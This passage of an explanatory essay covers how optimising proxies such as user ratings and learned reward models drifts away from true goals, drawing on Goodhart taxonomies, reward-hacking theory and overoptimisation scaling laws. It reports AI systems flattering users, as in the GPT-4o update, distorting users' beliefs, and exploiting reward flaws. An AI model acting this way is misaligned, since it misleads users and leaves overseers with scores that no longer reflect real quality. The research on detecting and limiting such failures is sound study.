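The best evidence about real ratings comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

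The exceptions are informative. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when people had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written for them. Many of these users said in the same conversation that they regretted it. Ratings can therefore register harm that users have noticed, but they miss it when users still believe what the assistant told them. (Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical.)

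This is a reason to use ratings carefully, but they are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, people whose first-day ratings included a larger share of hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active that week, and a thumbs-down share ten points higher went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the assistant probably gave more hearts.

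Han and colleagues also argue that the usual alternative, paid annotators, is no closer to the target. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so an assistant trained on their choices learns what the researchers think users should want. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and a developer who treats every kind word as flattery would override a reasonable wish. Sharma and colleagues, who criticize short-term ratings, share part of this concern. They warn that an assistant can also disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even when the intent is good.

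A developer can respect users' judgment and still choose when to ask for it. People can say immediately whether an explanation was clear or a piece of code ran, but a tenant who asked for advice about rent can usefully rate it only after the landlord has responded. If the developer asked for ratings again two months later, it would get fewer answers, and probably none from tenants who had stopped using the assistant because the advice was bad.

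## Why optimising a proxy separates it from its target

A proxy can follow its target closely in ordinary cases and still lead a system to bad choices, because a system that maximises the proxy seeks out unusual cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a question, and the score for each is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as how confident the answer sounds:

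| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad but impressive | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the model's usual answers, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, yet the worst answer has the highest score. Suppose the model now writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*:

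| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A good answer is usually chosen when there are only four candidates, but among 100 there is an 87% chance that at least one is bad yet impressive, and that one is chosen instead. The chosen answer's average score rises as the number of candidates grows, so a team that watched only the score would see steady progress.

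### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can separate a proxy from its target. *Regressional* failure happens because proxies contain error, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. A new podcast on Spotify that has an excellent first week among only 16 listeners, for example, may owe part of its score to luck. *Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which it no longer relates to the target in the usual way. Thumbs-up ratings usually indicate a good answer, but they probably stopped doing so when the GPT-4o update learned to flatter users.

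*Causal* failure happens when the proxy and the target are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. At Meta, people gave hearts to the last message of a pleasant conversation, but an assistant's saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. *Adversarial* failure happens when people with their own goals exploit the proxy, as subprime lenders did when they sold loans whose borrowers had acceptable credit scores, without asking about the borrowers' jobs.

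The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. Regressional failure needs only ordinary measurement error, but it still deserves its own category because it is the mildest kind and the easiest to calculate.

### The simplest model

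Suppose the proxy *P* is the target *T* plus an independent error *E*, and both *T* and *E* follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. The expected target then rises in a straight line with the proxy, and the slope of that line is the covariance of *T* and *P* divided by the variance of *P*. Because the error is independent, the covariance is just var(T), and the variance of *P* is var(T) + var(E). The expected target for a candidate with proxy score *p* is therefore

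**E[T | P = p] = p × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))**

If the two variances are equal, a candidate with a score of 3 has an expected target value of 1.5. The proxy overstates the target, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average, so more optimisation always helps.

An owner who knows the variances can correct the exaggeration. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose var(T) is 1, one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. Their expected targets are 0.75 and 1, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. Spotify's podcast estimates include this correction. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat.

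### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how the error is distributed. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly, as *x* grows, than any exponential e^(−cx) with *c* above zero. Huge values are then rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one whose density is (2/π)/(1 + x²)². Both errors have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is normal with variance 1 in both cases.

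| Proxy score | Expected target, normal error | Expected target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

With a normal error, a score of 10 would almost never occur, and the most likely explanation for one would be an excellent candidate with an equally large positive error. With the heavy-tailed error, about one candidate in 5,000 scores above 10, and nearly all of those who do are ordinary candidates with very large errors. Both proxies have a correlation of about 0.71 with the target, and the heavy-tailed one is better for modest scores.

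In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about a system that accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the target and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected target among accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected target rises without limit.

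*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the normal case a weak Goodhart's law. The strong version occurs when the error has a thicker tail than the target, so among the top scores, higher proxy scores go with lower target values, as in the last rows of the table.

Even light tails offer no guarantee if the error depends on the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normal with variance 1. The error has mean zero and variance 4 for candidates whose target value lies between −1 and 1, and is always zero for the rest. Almost every candidate with a very high score has a target value below 1, because a large error on a candidate in the middle range is much more likely than a very high target value.

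In tests of two publicly available reward models, the scores for answers written by a language model had light tails. This suggests that the errors did too, although no search could cover every possible text. Online behaviour may have heavier tails, since a small group of people produces a large share of all ad clicks.

### Objectives that leave something out

In these models the proxy measures the whole target imperfectly, but a proxy can also measure part of the target perfectly and ignore the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this case with a content recommendation platform. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The four goods compete for limited attention and space, so the model requires their squares to add up to no more than 100. The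 system maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and the system gradually shifts resources away from them:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, increasing the proxy also serves the designer's goal, because the designer would give up some diversity for more revenue. After the second row, each exchange does the designer more harm than good, but the system continues because its objective doesn't include diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system converges, everything its objective omits ends up at the lowest possible level, because the system could trade any remaining diversity for a little more revenue.

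Their main theorem gives the conditions under which maximising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough leaves the owner worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Loosely, the first condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of something is worth less or takes more resources to produce. The second is that something the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

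The theorem assumes that the attributes compete. If a platform can raise revenue by fixing a slow page, it doesn't have to lose any diversity. The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimising until nothing more can be gained, which few companies do. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have since proved the less dramatic result that an agent trained on a limited set of measures must put too little effort into whatever the measures omit.

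### When nobody could exploit a proxy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if one way of behaving can have a higher proxy value than another but a lower true value. If a proxy is not hackable, it is completely safe, because raising its value can never lower the true value.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, with nothing in between. The one omitted room is then never worth more to the owner than a room the reward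 counts.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the kitchen with one that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else:

| Behaviour | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lazier robot has the higher proxy value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives all behaviour the same value.

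The condition is so strict because the value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation. Two such sums are like two evenly sloping hillsides over the same map. Unless both slope in exactly the same direction, some step leads uphill on one and downhill on the other, and a system that can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction could take that step. This remains true when the system is restricted to behaviour with high proxy values, but some simplified proxies are safe when it can choose only from a finite list of behaviours.

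Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, because their definition counts any misleading pair of behaviours, including behaviour that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with the target under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that proxy does worse on the target than the ordinary behaviour does. In the example of the three answers, this happens once the model has 19 or more to choose from.

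### An experiment with a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the separation in language models at OpenAI. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

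They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from where they started. The *KL divergence* between new probabilities *P* and old probabilities *Q* is the sum, over all possible answers, of P × log(P/Q). It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score *R*:

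**Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)**

**Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)**

With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, picking from about 150 answers would give the highest gold score, and picking from 24 million would erase the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

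Larger proxy models and more comparison labels delayed the fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise noticeably more, though the experiments covered only two sizes.

A normally distributed error that is independent of quality can't explain these curves, because it would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in similar models, think the errors depend on quality, in that the features that inflate a reward model's score also tend to make an answer worse.

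The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between a rater's choice and what the person needed. A proxy that perfectly imitated the raters would have shown no overoptimisation here, yet it could still have rewarded flattery.

### What later work has added

The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

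Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

**√min(log M, K)**

The proof uses a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. Generating more answers and choosing the best has diminishing returns in this model, since the best of *N* answers is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. The formula implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. Moving less than this wastes some of the data, and moving more risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

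The researchers tested the data part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*. A formula with log *M* instead of its square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, the 500-fold increase in data across this range would raise it by only about 40%. The gold model supplied the labels, so the formula still needs to be tested on human preferences.

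The evidence on whether more capable models overoptimise more is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier findings that more capable agents often find and exploit flaws in a reward, getting higher proxy scores but lower true ones than weaker agents. In language models, however, larger reward models have fewer flaws and are harder to exploit, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

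Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a system that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system will bring about a catastrophe, because specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. If a coding agent for an electricity grid acted at random, it would do little harm, since nobody would accept its code. Only a very competent agent could reach the extreme outcomes that its objective wrongly favours.

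The argument relies on the assumption that nearly all the outcomes such an agent could reach are far worse than the present. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign, and they prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results.

### Testing the remedies

**Less optimisation** is effective against extremal failure and heavy-tailed errors. In the opening example, choosing from four answers gives better quality than choosing from 100. Less optimisation does little if the proxy is misleading from the start, as when a company raises visits by nagging people. It also requires some measurements of the target, because the proxy score doesn't show when to stop.

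Developers often limit optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if errors in the score have heavy tails. A model could raise its average score by occasionally producing something worthless with an enormous score, while behaving normally the rest of the time and so staying close to the original. Capping the score prevents this, but a cap is harmful when extreme scores are accurate. A trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the cap.

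Averaging several proxies mainly reduces regressional failure. In the simplest model, where target and error have equal variances, a score of 3 means an expected target of 1.5. If 3 is instead the average of four proxies with independent errors, the expected target is 2.4. But if half of each error's variance is common to all four, the expected target is only about 1.8, and adding more proxies could not raise it above 2. Clicks, likes and watch time probably share errors like this, since an irresistible but worthless video raises all of them.

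For chat assistants, developers can train several reward models and trust the scores less when they differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists this as a practical response to overoptimisation. It helps with answers that one model scores too highly but the others do not. Another way to use several proxies is to add one for something the objective had omitted, which directly addresses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's problem.

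Constraints can also protect what an objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system can't change the omitted things, every gain in a properly designed proxy is a real gain. In their recommendation example, however, holding diversity and well-being at 7 would have blocked all improvement, because the platform had no spare resources. Requiring both to stay above 5 would have led to the best result, but a designer may not know enough to choose 5. Constraints also cover only what somebody thought to measure, which didn't include flattery in the GPT-4o update.

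**Refreshing the proxy** with new data on the target works best against extremal failure, because the new labels cover the unusual cases that the optimised system now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, and the extra rounds would not reduce regressional failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy repaired with human feedback won't lead to worse results than the system's original behaviour.

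Refreshing can also correct an incomplete objective. In the recommendation example, it is right to maximise revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5. A designer who regularly reconsiders which attributes matter most could stop at that point. The theory requires the system to change the world only slightly between updates, which is a serious difficulty when the target takes years to observe, as with mortgages.

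Addressing causal failure requires experimental data, because more records of what users normally do would repeat the misleading correlation. The owner has to change the proxy and see whether the target changes too, much as Pandora varied the number of ads to see how listening changed.

None of the four remedies fully addresses adversarial failure, because people can adapt to each new version of the proxy. Giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake helps, as in the Kenyan experiment, but changing what people gain from exploiting the proxy may work better. For example, a mortgage lender that has to keep enough of its loans still has a reason to interview borrowers.

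### Moderate pressure

These theorems mostly describe what could happen, or what happens in the limit, and real systems often stop well short of that limit. Optimisation always helps in the simplest model, and in the heavy-tailed example it helps up to a score of nearly 3, which only about one candidate in 50 exceeds. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose at first. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also describe a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The agreement between short and long tests at Netflix is also consistent with optimisation stopping short of the limit, since most changes to a mature product are small.

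How much optimisation pressure counts as moderate depends on the proxy, and can't be judged from how well the proxy has worked on ordinary cases. An owner who measured the target for 100 random candidates could hardly tell the normal error from the heavy-tailed one. Measuring it only for candidates with scores above 5 would separate them easily, because the average target would be more than 2.5 with the normal error and less than 1 with the heavy-tailed one. A company with enough long-run data to check only a few cases would learn more from those its system rates highest than from a random sample.
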